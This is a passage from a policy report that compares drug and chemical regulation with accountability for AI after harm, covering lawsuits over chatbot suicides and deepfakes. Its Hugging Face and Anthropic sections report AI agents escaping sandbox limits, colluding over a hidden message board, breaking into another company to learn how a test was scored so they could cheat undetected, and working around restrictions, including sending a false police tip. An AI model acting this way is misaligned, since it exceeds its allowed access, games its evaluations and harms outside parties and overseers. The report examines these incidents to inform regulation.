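The exact numbers depend on rough assumptions. If only one in ten of the drugs tested were good, the best threshold for the pancreatic cancer trial in the table would be about 8.5 percent. The model also assumes a fixed supply of drugs, but companies would probably submit more useless drugs if over a quarter of them could pass. Even so, 8.5 percent is much looser than 2.5 percent, and using the same threshold for every disease is hard to defend.

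### Accelerated and emergency routes

For serious diseases, the FDA mostly changes the speed of review and the type of evidence it accepts. Besides priority review and accelerated approval, it offers fast-track and breakthrough status, which give a company more help from reviewers. Montazerhodjat and Lo found no mention of a looser statistical threshold in the published descriptions of these programmes. About 63 percent of the new drugs that the United States approved between August 2024 and August 2025 had some kind of expedited review, compared with about 4 percent in the EU, according to Pink Sheet's *38 Versus Just 2*.

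The agency can also make exceptions to its rules. In the 1970s it accepted one trial of about 50 patients, instead of the usual two trials, for a drug that cut the death rate from a brain infection from 70 percent to under 30 percent. Wardell thought this was sensible, though he would have preferred a less rigid rule.

In an emergency, the FDA can authorise a product before full approval. It did this for the first COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, three weeks after the company applied. Mulligan argues that this speed had unprecedented benefits because the vaccines helped the economy as well as people's health. He adds that people waiting for a treatment may turn to unproven remedies that the FDA doesn't control, a harm that most studies of delay leave out.

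The FDA is now more open to using evidence from outside a trial. Its draft guidance covers using Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with what researchers already knew, to produce the main evidence for a drug. It had published such guidance for medical devices in 2010 but not for drugs, according to Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026). These methods could make some trials smaller, but the FDA would still have to decide which kind of mistake is worse.

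### Who can afford review

Large companies can bear the cost of review more easily than small ones. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. By the 1970s, seven of the 36 American companies doing drug research accounted for half of the new compounds tested in people. Large companies may therefore welcome regulation, as capture theory suggests. They could do so even if the FDA has a great deal of power over the industry, as Carpenter's history of the agency describes.

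The effect of drug review on competition is clearest for generics, because doctors already know that the original drug works. In 2015 the median generic waited 42 months for approval, according to Mulligan, and about a quarter of markets had only one generic manufacturer. A lone generic cost 6 percent less than the brand, but when there were two, they cost 48 percent less. In 2017 the FDA and Congress gave priority to drugs with few competitors, and approvals rose from 54 a month in the two years before the change to 73 a month in the two years after.

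### A month's delay to an AI model

Out of Control applies the case against the FDA to AI. The essay responds to Kevin Hassett, President Trump's chief economic adviser, who said the administration might allow advanced models to be released only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff soon softened this. The essay points out that a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while an AI model often lasts only 10 to 15 months. A general-purpose model can also help with many tasks, from reading scans to finding security flaws, so a delay might hold back the whole economy.

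Discovery and trials take up most of those 10 to 15 years. The FDA's review is much shorter. For new drugs in 2024, the median time from submission to approval was 11.7 months, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year*. A review that long would still make many AI models obsolete before release. A one-month review would do far less damage, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

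The harm from a delay depends first on what people can use in the meantime. A patient with an untreatable cancer has nothing, but someone waiting for a new AI model still has the previous one, so a month's delay only deprives them of a month of the new model's improvements. If beta blockers would have saved 10,000 lives a year, each month of delay led to about 830 deaths, and nine years led to 90,000. A month's delay to an AI model would lead to as many deaths only if the new model would have saved 830 more people that month than the previous one. That could happen if it found flaws in hospital computers before attackers did. But a regulator could let security teams use the model during the review, and the essay itself supports early access for them.

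The total delay also depends on whether each review holds up work on the next model. Suppose a developer releases a model every 12 months. If it builds the next model while the regulator reviews the current one, a one-month review keeps users one month behind. If the developer has to wait for revenue or feedback from users before it can continue, each cycle takes 13 months, and after 12 releases users are a year behind. A rule that covered use inside the company could have a similar effect, because developers use their own models in research.

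An AI developer has more to lose from a month's delay than a drug company does. A month is 8 percent of the sales life of a model that lasts a year, but only about 1 percent of the 8.9 years of patent protection that a typical new drug had left in 1977. Users might also switch to a rival's unreviewed model, much as patients turned to unproven remedies before the COVID-19 vaccines. If the rule covered only frontier models, it would harm small companies less than the essay suggests, because few of them can afford to train such models. It could still delay developers who give their models away.

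These calculations assume that a one-month review would take only a month. An official who clears a model that later helps an attacker will get the blame, while few people will notice benefits that arrive late, so AI reviewers would have the same reason as drug reviewers to ask for one more test. A legal deadline would limit the delay, but the FDA's record suggests that reviewers may make worse decisions when a deadline is close.

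## Did chemical testing and disclosure rules reduce harm?

A testing rule produces evidence about a chemical's hazards, but it reduces harm only if a regulator or company acts on that evidence. Disclosure rules depend on public pressure, embarrassment or a company reconsidering its own choices. AI laws so far rely mostly on disclosure, so the two kinds of rule are worth judging separately.

### What REACH produced

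According to Citeline's *REACH Phase-In Registration Is Over. Now What?*, European companies had filed nearly 90,000 registrations by the final deadline for existing chemicals in 2018. Many of these registrations were incomplete. Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017) reports that ECHA, the EU's chemicals agency, ran 183 new checks in 2016 and found that about 91 percent of the dossiers lacked "crucial" information. Kennedys' *ECHA guidance on rectifying information gaps in dossiers* puts the share at 93 percent for the dossiers ECHA checked fully in 2021.

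ECHA focuses on substances it is concerned about, so these shares probably overstate the problem. But a broader German government study found that only 31 percent of high-volume chemicals had compliant registrations, according to Food Packaging Forum.

Companies usually supply the missing data when ECHA insists. ECHA reports that in roughly the first ten years it concluded 1,442 evaluations, of which 1,235 ended with compliant information. Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency judged 70 percent of 241 company replies sufficient in 2025. But in those first ten years ECHA had checked only 1,780 dossiers, a small fraction of the total. "No data, no market" has therefore meant in practice that a company could sell a chemical for years with some of the data missing.

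Europe has restricted far more chemicals than the United States, where the EPA restricted only five in 27 years under the original Act. ECHA had processed 36 restriction proposals by early 2021. The European Commission has adopted 11 restrictions since 2022 and had six more in the final stages in July 2026, according to EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026).

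ECHA's *Restricting hazardous chemicals protects millions of Europeans from serious diseases* (2021) estimates that restrictions bring health benefits worth €2.1 billion a year and cost €0.5 billion. These figures cover only the 12 of 36 proposals that came with estimates of both. Chemistry World reports that all the restrictions proposed from 2010 to 2020 cost €1.7 billion a year. If the remaining restrictions had no health benefits, the ratio of benefits to costs would fall from about four to about 1.2. That assumption is too pessimistic, since unpriced benefits can still be real, but the official ratio does depend on which restrictions it includes.

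The benefits are also forecasts for the coming decades, from the agency that runs the system. Analysts estimated how many cancers, allergies and other illnesses the restrictions would prevent, but did not count patients before and after the restrictions took effect.

### Measured exposure and illness

Studies that measure exposure or illness mostly follow one substance at a time. Some of the best evidence concerns hexavalent chromium in wet cement, which can give builders a lasting skin allergy. EU law has limited it since January 2005, and the limit later became part of REACH. Researchers at the University of Manchester found that British dermatologists diagnosed fewer chromium allergies after the limit began, with the clearest fall among workers likely to handle cement. This is a measured reduction in illness, but REACH's requirement to supply data played no part in it, since doctors had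 known about the hazard for decades.

The evidence on phthalates, a group of chemicals that soften plastic, is harder to interpret. German scientists have collected urine samples from students since the 1980s, and these show large falls in exposure to several phthalates. Much of the decline came before the main REACH controls took effect, so earlier laws on toys and cosmetics probably contributed, along with voluntary product changes by companies. Exposure to some newer plastic softeners rose over the same period.

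REACH also requires companies to get permission, called authorisation, to keep using some of the most hazardous substances. Product Safety Letter reports that use had fallen by 97 percent in the first 24 authorisations that ECHA reviewed. ECHA says its committees' advice has "substantially reduced" exposure. A fall that large almost certainly reduces exposure to the substance, but it doesn't show whether people are healthier, which depends partly on what the companies used instead.

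Even less is known about how US reviews of new chemicals affected health. Some companies withdrew their notices during these reviews, but researchers can't measure a chemical in people's blood if nobody makes it. They would have to estimate how dangerous it would have been and how many people would have come into contact with it, usually without any test results.

When a company withdraws a widely used chemical, the effects are much easier to measure. After 3M stopped making PFOS, the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than 80 percent between 1999–2000 and 2017–18, according to US government surveys. The EPA had pressed 3M to stop, but no pre-market test was involved.

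### Replacing a chemical with a close relative

A restriction may achieve little if companies switch to a similar but less thoroughly tested chemical. The usual example is bisphenol A (BPA), which can mimic the hormone oestrogen. Manufacturers used it in hard plastics, food can linings and the coating on till receipts. After years of research and bad publicity, many companies looked for a substitute.

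Some manufacturers replaced bisphenol A (BPA) with bisphenol S (BPS), which has a similar structure and works in much the same way in receipts. A product labelled "BPA-free" could therefore contain BPS. A US government survey in 2013–14 found BPS in about nine out of ten urine samples. The EU restricted BPA in till receipts from January 2020, and paper manufacturers switched largely to BPS. By then, laboratory studies had found that BPS has hormonal effects broadly similar to those of BPA. In 2023 the EU added BPS to its list of substances of very high concern because it can damage reproduction and disrupt hormones.

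Nobody knows whether the switch made people more or less healthy overall. It made sense for companies because a chemical similar to the old one will often work in the same machines and recipe, whereas a very different one may require a new product design. The similar chemical also looks safer because fewer scientists have studied it.

Rules that deal with one chemical at a time encourage companies to replace a restricted chemical with a close relative. Suppose five related chemicals are equally useful and equally harmful, and regulators need eight years to restrict each one. If companies move to the next chemical each time, the harm can continue for 40 years. A restriction on the whole group would end it after eight. REACH's tonnage bands add to the problem because a new substitute starts with low sales and so faces light data requirements. A drug company that replaced an active ingredient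 with a close relative would have to run new trials before selling it.

When the EPA reviews a new chemical, it compares the molecular structure with those of known chemicals, so it can catch an obvious relative of a harmful one. In 2009 the agency let DuPont make GenX, a replacement for PFOA, on condition that the company capture or destroy 99 percent of its emissions from the new process. But GenX also formed as a by-product elsewhere at DuPont's plant in Fayetteville, North Carolina, and the conditions did not cover that source. The plant discharged GenX into the Cape Fear River, which supplies drinking water to Wilmington, for years before residents learned of it in 2017.

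In 2021 the EPA set a lower safe daily dose for GenX than it had set for PFOA in 2016. It has since cut the PFOA dose to well below the GenX dose, so GenX may still be less toxic. The EPA had recognised that the two chemicals were similar and imposed controls, but it had assessed one manufacturing process and missed another.

Regulators can avoid this cycle by restricting a group of related chemicals together, as the EU did with four phthalates. ECHA estimated that this would bring €235 million a year in benefits and €17.6 million in costs, according to Food Packaging Forum. But a group rule may also remove a harmless chemical along with the dangerous ones, and this becomes more likely as the group gets larger.

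### The Toxics Release Inventory after Bhopal

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, according to EPA's *More on EPCRA*. The Act was mainly about preparing for accidents. *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (Graham and Miller, 2001) explains that the Act's sponsors added a little-noticed requirement at the last minute that manufacturers tell the public how much of each listed chemical they released every year. Most of these releases were routine and legal. The disaster therefore helped to pass a rule about a different problem, as thalidomide had in 1962.

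The resulting database is the Toxics Release Inventory. A factory originally had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or processed more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds in some other way. It reported each chemical separately on a standard form, so anyone could compare factories or follow one over time. The law set no limit on releases. Neither the EPA nor most environmental groups took much interest in the inventory, since publishing figures seemed weaker than enforcing a pollution standard.

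When factories first reported their toxic air releases, the total came to 2.7 billion pounds a year. In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman had estimated 80 million pounds a year, and companies had dismissed his estimate as paranoia.

Reported releases then fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, counting only chemicals that were on the list throughout. The decline has continued, though not every year. EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* reports a 54 percent drop over 25 years, while the US economy grew by 75 percent. Reported releases rose by about 10 percent from 2021 to 2023 (Borst, 2025). Part of that rise came from natural gas processors, many of which reported for the first time in 2022 (EPA, 2024).

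### Why reported releases fell

Some of the decline reflected changes in reporting rather than less waste. A factory could stop reporting a waste stream if it reclassified the activity as recovery within its production process. Graham and Miller cite a study that attributed half of the reported waste reductions between 1991 and 1994 to such changes.

The reporting thresholds also distort the totals. Suppose a factory uses 11,000 pounds of a chemical and releases 2,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 1,800. Its releases have fallen by only 200 pounds, but the database shows a drop of 2,000 because the factory is now below the threshold and no longer has to report. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimated that effects of this kind could account for up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

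Factories also report their own figures, and they may use "reasonable estimates" where they lack suitable measurements (EPA, 2025). *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared reported air emissions with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. The large drops that companies reported did not always appear in the readings.

Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of real measurements, 1 is the first digit about 30 percent of the time and 9 less than 5 percent. The monitors' readings for lead and nitric acid followed a similar declining pattern, but the companies' figures did not, which suggests the companies were not reporting accurate estimates. Errors can also make pollution look worse than it is. ProPublica investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland, Oregon, and found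 it did not exist.

Other causes explain part of the real decline. Congress tightened controls on toxic air pollution in 1990, and air releases fell by 61 percent between 1988 and 1999. Three pulp and paper mills alone accounted for 40 percent of the fall in discharges to rivers and other surface water. One closed, one cut production because demand was weak, and the third installed pollution controls under a settlement with the EPA.

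Yet disclosure may have contributed to some of these other causes. The unexpectedly large totals helped build support for the 1990 law, according to Graham and Miller. Executives also wanted their companies off the published lists of top polluters, which encouraged quick fixes such as switching from listed chemicals to unlisted ones that might be just as toxic. The lists ranked companies by pounds released, so a company could improve its position without making anyone safer.

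Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp, in *Information Disclosure Policy*, found evidence that the effect of disclosure depends on how the data are presented. Companies released fewer pounds of chemicals where states only passed on the data, but the estimated health risk barely changed. That risk fell significantly where states analysed the data and published more useful reports. Comparing states is more informative than looking at the national trend, though states that put more work into their reports may also have differed in other ways.

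Disclosure can also shift pollution to places where companies don't have to report it. US power plants that emit at least 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide must disclose their emissions. Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* (2024) found that companies with plants on both sides of the cutoff reduced emission rates at those that had to report, while rates at their exempt plants rose by 25 to 60 percent.

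The inventory probably reduced some pollution, but nobody can say how much of the national decline it caused. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure* argues that the inventory's reputation has led people to assume that disclosure works in general.

### The drinking-water reports

Stronger evidence comes from a rule about tap water. In 1996 Congress required local water suppliers to report to their customers each year on contaminants and any violations of federal standards. The first reports, covering 1998, appeared in 1999. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to every household, while smaller ones could make it available less directly.

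In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) used that cutoff to study 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared the change in violations among suppliers that had to mail reports with the change among the others. As in Rogers's study of medical devices, this removes trends that affected both groups. They found that mailing reports reduced total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. Before the rule, the large suppliers had averaged about one violation every two years (Bennear and Olmstead, *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*).

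The main weakness of this design is that large suppliers might have improved faster anyway. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, repeated the test with 46,900 suppliers across the country. They matched suppliers that had to publish a report with similar ones serving 500 people or fewer, which only had to provide a report on request. Annual health violations per supplier fell by 0.023 among those that had to publish and rose by about 0.016 among the others. The difference of 0.039 is about a third of the publishing suppliers' average of 0.119 violations a year. Across the roughly 21,000 suppliers that had to publish, that comes to about 800 fewer violations a year.

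The effect lasted for all four years that Baker and colleagues could examine. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the rule had begun in an earlier year, which suggests that the two groups were not already diverging before it took effect. But the effect was no longer detectable in one check that excluded suppliers serving more than 10,000 people, so these larger suppliers may account for much of it.

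The two studies also differ on what mattered. In Massachusetts, the suppliers that improved were those that had to mail reports. Nationally, any duty to publish seemed to help, and the evidence that mailing helped further was mixed. Bennear and Olmstead first thought suppliers feared a political reaction. The later study found no consistent difference by customers' income, education or politics, and its researchers now think suppliers more likely learned to run their systems better. Neither study tested these explanations directly. Suppliers may also have improved because managers disliked putting their names to a list of failures, whoever read it.

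The number of violations is a closer measure of harm than pounds of an unspecified chemical, but water suppliers can manipulate it too. Under the bacteria standard of the time, a supplier that took at least 40 samples a month broke the rule if more than 5 percent tested positive. A supplier with three positives out of 40 was therefore in violation. If it took 20 more samples and all were clean, its rate fell to 5 percent and it met the standard, although the water was the same. *Sampling out* found that some Massachusetts suppliers were taking extra samples in this way.

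Baker and colleagues could not check for extra sampling nationally, but they looked at disinfectant use and found no sign that suppliers had reduced bacteria by adding so much that they broke the limits on its harmful by-products. Neither study counted how many people fell ill.

### Measured effects and plausible ones

| Design | What researchers have measured | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
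| Limiting or withdrawing a known hazard | Fewer chromium allergies in Britain, much less PFOS in Americans' blood | How many other limits worked as well |
| Compulsory data under REACH | Gaps in dossiers and how often companies fill them | How much illness the data prevented |
| US review of new chemicals | Notices withdrawn and controls imposed | How harmful the abandoned chemicals would have been |
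| A public inventory of releases | Lower reported totals, and lower estimated risk where states analysed the data | How much of the national fall disclosure caused |
| Reports to customers about broken standards | About a third fewer health violations | Whether fewer people fell ill |

Broad testing requirements cover thousands of chemicals and can stop an exposure before it begins, so they may well have prevented more illness than the water reports did. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Without test data, regulators would have found it harder to justify many restrictions, and some companies must have dropped a chemical after seeing their own results.

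The water reports were easier to interpret than the inventory because federal law already set limits on contaminants and required suppliers to test for them. Customers could learn from a report that their supplier had broken a rule. A factory's entry in the inventory gave only a quantity, and readers had to work out for themselves whether it was dangerous. A law that requires an AI developer to publish test results without specifying which results are unacceptable is more like the inventory.

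Researchers could measure the effect of the water reports because Congress set different duties for suppliers of different sizes and the EPA had records of violations from before the rule began. An AI disclosure law with a size threshold would allow a similar comparison only if someone recorded harmful incidents both above and below the threshold, starting before the law took effect.

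## Has accountability for AI followed harm so far?

AI developers have faced lawsuits, inquiries and some new laws since 2024, and most of these followed an injury reported in the news. The main exceptions are the rules on frontier models, which legislators passed because they feared disasters that had not yet happened.

### Chatbots and suicide

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October, alleging that the app had caused his death. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen's (2026) review of the court records, the defendants argued that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all her claims.

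In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its alleged lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties agreed to settle before trial in January 2026, as part of a deal that covered other families. Garcia dropped the suit permanently on 15 October, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. The terms of her settlement are not in the court record. Moen reports that, as of late October, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or injury.

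Character.AI announced new protections for teenagers on the day Garcia sued, and in November 2025 it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. The first changes may not have been enough. Kentucky alleges in a lawsuit that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, could not reproduce this behaviour in October 2026, but one reporter making a few attempts would easily miss a rare failure.

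The first such case against OpenAI came from the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. Their complaint, filed that August, alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls a month later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met the company's leaders and said he was "encouraged" by their response, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

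California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025. Since January 2026, operators have had to:

- tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- follow a published procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts
- remind users they know to be children to take a break at least every three hours.

From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they refer users to crisis services. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

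The law does not require companies to show that a chatbot is safe before they offer it. A stricter bill would have come closer to that by barring companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. While the bill was pending, the law firm Kelley Drye noted that its text described unprotected access as a "reckless social experiment" on children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the milder law and vetoed the stricter bill on the same day, saying that the stricter bill might ban the products for minors altogether.

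Lawsuits have continued since then. In April 2026 a 15-year-old in Lebanon, Mathias Habib, died after telling ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. His father alleges that the chatbot romanticised death and neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. OpenAI already offered parental controls, but the father says the family had never worried about the technology, so they had little reason to look for the controls. The father's suit is one of 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI before a judge in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

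### Sexualised images

People began using AI to put women's faces into pornographic videos in late 2017. The victims had little legal protection at first, although Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover these fakes in 2019. The tools then became cheap enough for schoolchildren to use. In October 2023, girls at high schools in New Jersey and Texas found that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them. Some of the victims campaigned for a federal law, and President Trump signed the Take It Down Act in May 2025.

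The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not require companies that build image generators to test whether their tools can be used to make fake nude images of real people.

That gap mattered in the last days of 2025, when users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women and girls in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Consumer groups had asked US authorities to investigate xAI's image tools in August 2025, after the company launched a "spicy" setting.

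Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator, California and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026. X restricted the feature that month. Regulators could move quickly partly because Britain and the EU already had online safety laws. The US Senate also passed a bill that would let victims sue the people who make such images.

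### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses and had reduced their usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another. They got around both limits, worked together, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

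An internal team at OpenAI saw warning signs in late May, about six weeks before the attack, when it noticed an agent exchanging messages and found cases of forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how significant the earlier signs were, so they made some repairs and let the tests resume. The wider risk was also known. The Decoder reports that METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, had already documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

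Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and discovered only on 20 July that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI made its role public a day later.

OpenAI then invited METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to investigate. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the copy of their report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mostly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat without being caught.

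The researchers saw far more than outsiders usually do, including the agents' written reasoning, and said that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. But Greenblatt (2026) acknowledges in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had asked them to look at 7 to 13 July. The report therefore says much more about what the agents did than about what OpenAI's staff had noticed in May. An FDA inspector investigating a drug company would not need an invitation and could ask for the earlier records.

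California has tried to get further through the courts. On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company had used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks, which OpenAI's account partly supports. California wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

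The closest parallel in drug history to the Hugging Face attack is Merrell's distribution of thalidomide, which injured Americans while the company was supposedly still testing it. In both cases the product did harm before anyone could buy it. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the model chiefly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it. One group of state attorneys general missed this point. They accused OpenAI of having "released" the model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

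The parallel is limited because the known damage at Hugging Face was to computer systems and data, and no one appears to have been physically hurt. But Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, whereas Merrell's patients had at least accepted a tablet from their doctor.

### Anthropic's report and the federal inquiry

Anthropic disclosed similar problems on 9 October 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage. But the police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to find and report it. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

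The following week, Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. It usually cannot fine a company for a first offence of this kind, but it can impose an order and seek fines if the company breaks it. The inquiry has so far produced no finding against either company.

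Anthropic's report shows that a company can disclose a problem before anyone has been seriously hurt. But Anthropic published it after the attack on Hugging Face had made such incidents a public issue, so its timing is weak evidence of whether the company would have published it otherwise.

### What a claimant must prove

A family suing over a chatbot usually claims negligence and strict product liability. To prove negligence, they must show that the company owed the user a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused the injury. To prove strict product liability, they must show that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the company was careless.

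Focal News reports that the second claim is available only if ChatGPT is a product, and that OpenAI argues it is a service. The distinction matters a lot in California because of a 1978 ruling by the state's Supreme Court. Under that ruling, once an injured person shows that a product's design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That moves part of the burden of proof to the company, but only after someone has been hurt.

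Plaintiffs must still prove causation under either claim, which is especially hard with suicide because so many people are already at risk. OpenAI has argued that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. His family says the chatbot made him worse and discouraged him from confiding in them, and both accounts could be true.

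The number of suicides among ChatGPT users is weak evidence of whether the chatbot causes or prevents them. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, and ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At the average rate, about 72,000 of those users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, but nobody could identify which users it had harmed or saved.

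Families have a written record of the exposure, which people who drank PFOA lacked. A jury may find a transcript that shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager more persuasive than any statistic, but the transcript cannot show what the teenager would have done without the chatbot.

Causation is easier to establish when the advice leads to a physical injury in a well-understood way. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman who died after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine. Stopping such a drug can cause seizures, but the parents would still have to show that she followed the schedule and would not have stopped taking the drug without it. Causation is even easier to establish in the Hugging Face attack, because the agents left detailed logs and no human decision came between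 their actions and the damage.

### How the states avoid the causation problem

State governments have mostly sued over what OpenAI told its customers. Florida sued first, in June 2026, seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Florida also claimed negligence and strict liability. Eight more states followed on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

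These states can win penalties for a misleading promise without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The approach had just worked against Meta, which agreed to a settlement in August. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) puts the settlement at $942 million. OpenAI says it has built stronger protections for young users than many competitors have, including a version of ChatGPT for teenagers that it launched in August.

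The strategy resembles the FDA's seizure of Elixir Sulfanilamide over its misleading name, and it has the same weakness. A company that sold an equally dangerous chatbot but promised less about its safety would be harder to sue.

California's case over Hugging Face also relies on public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers a whole community. Governments have used it against drug and chemical makers with mixed results, so a judge could accept or reject it in a case about AI. Three companies paid $305 million in 2019 to settle a Californian case over lead paint, which they or their predecessors had promoted decades earlier. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not extend to the sale of a lawful product.

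### Bills that would change liability

Some proposals before Congress in 2026 would make these cases easier to win, and others would make them harder. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, states and the federal government sue over defective designs and missing warnings. That definition would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, but families would still have to prove that the product caused the harm.

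A House Democrat has also published a draft bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that, on the same day, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a separate plan for "catastrophic" AI risks. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would instead protect developers who publish certain technical information from many suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors use their systems. Like the drafts on chemicals, these proposals will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass before then.

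The European Union has gone further on causation. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If a case is too technically complex for the injured person to prove that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, a court can presume either one if the person shows it is likely. A court can also presume a defect if the company refuses to hand over relevant evidence. This removes some of the advantage of staying ignorant, though a company that never ran a test still has no results to hand over. The EU adopted the directive in 2024, before any court had ruled on a chatbot death.

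### Where the pattern holds

The time between harm and response varies widely:

| Harm | Earlier warnings | Response | Time from harm to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teenager's suicide after using Character.AI, February 2024 | Reports of a similar death in Belgium in 2023 | California's chatbot law, October 2025 | 20 months |
| Fake sexual images, from late 2017 | None widely known before the first videos | Federal law, May 2025 | More than 7 years |
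| Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 | Consumer groups' complaint, August 2025 | British inquiry, January 2026 | About 2 weeks |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Signs seen inside OpenAI in late May | California's lawsuit, November 2026 | 4 months |

The chatbot cases fit the historical pattern best. The victims were identifiable, their grieving parents were willing to testify, and a law passed within two years of the death that first drew wide attention in the United States. The fake images fit the pattern less well, because thousands of women had been harmed for years before Congress acted. The victims who finally persuaded Congress to act were publicly identified schoolgirls, much as the *Henry Clay* mattered more than deadlier wrecks because of who was aboard.

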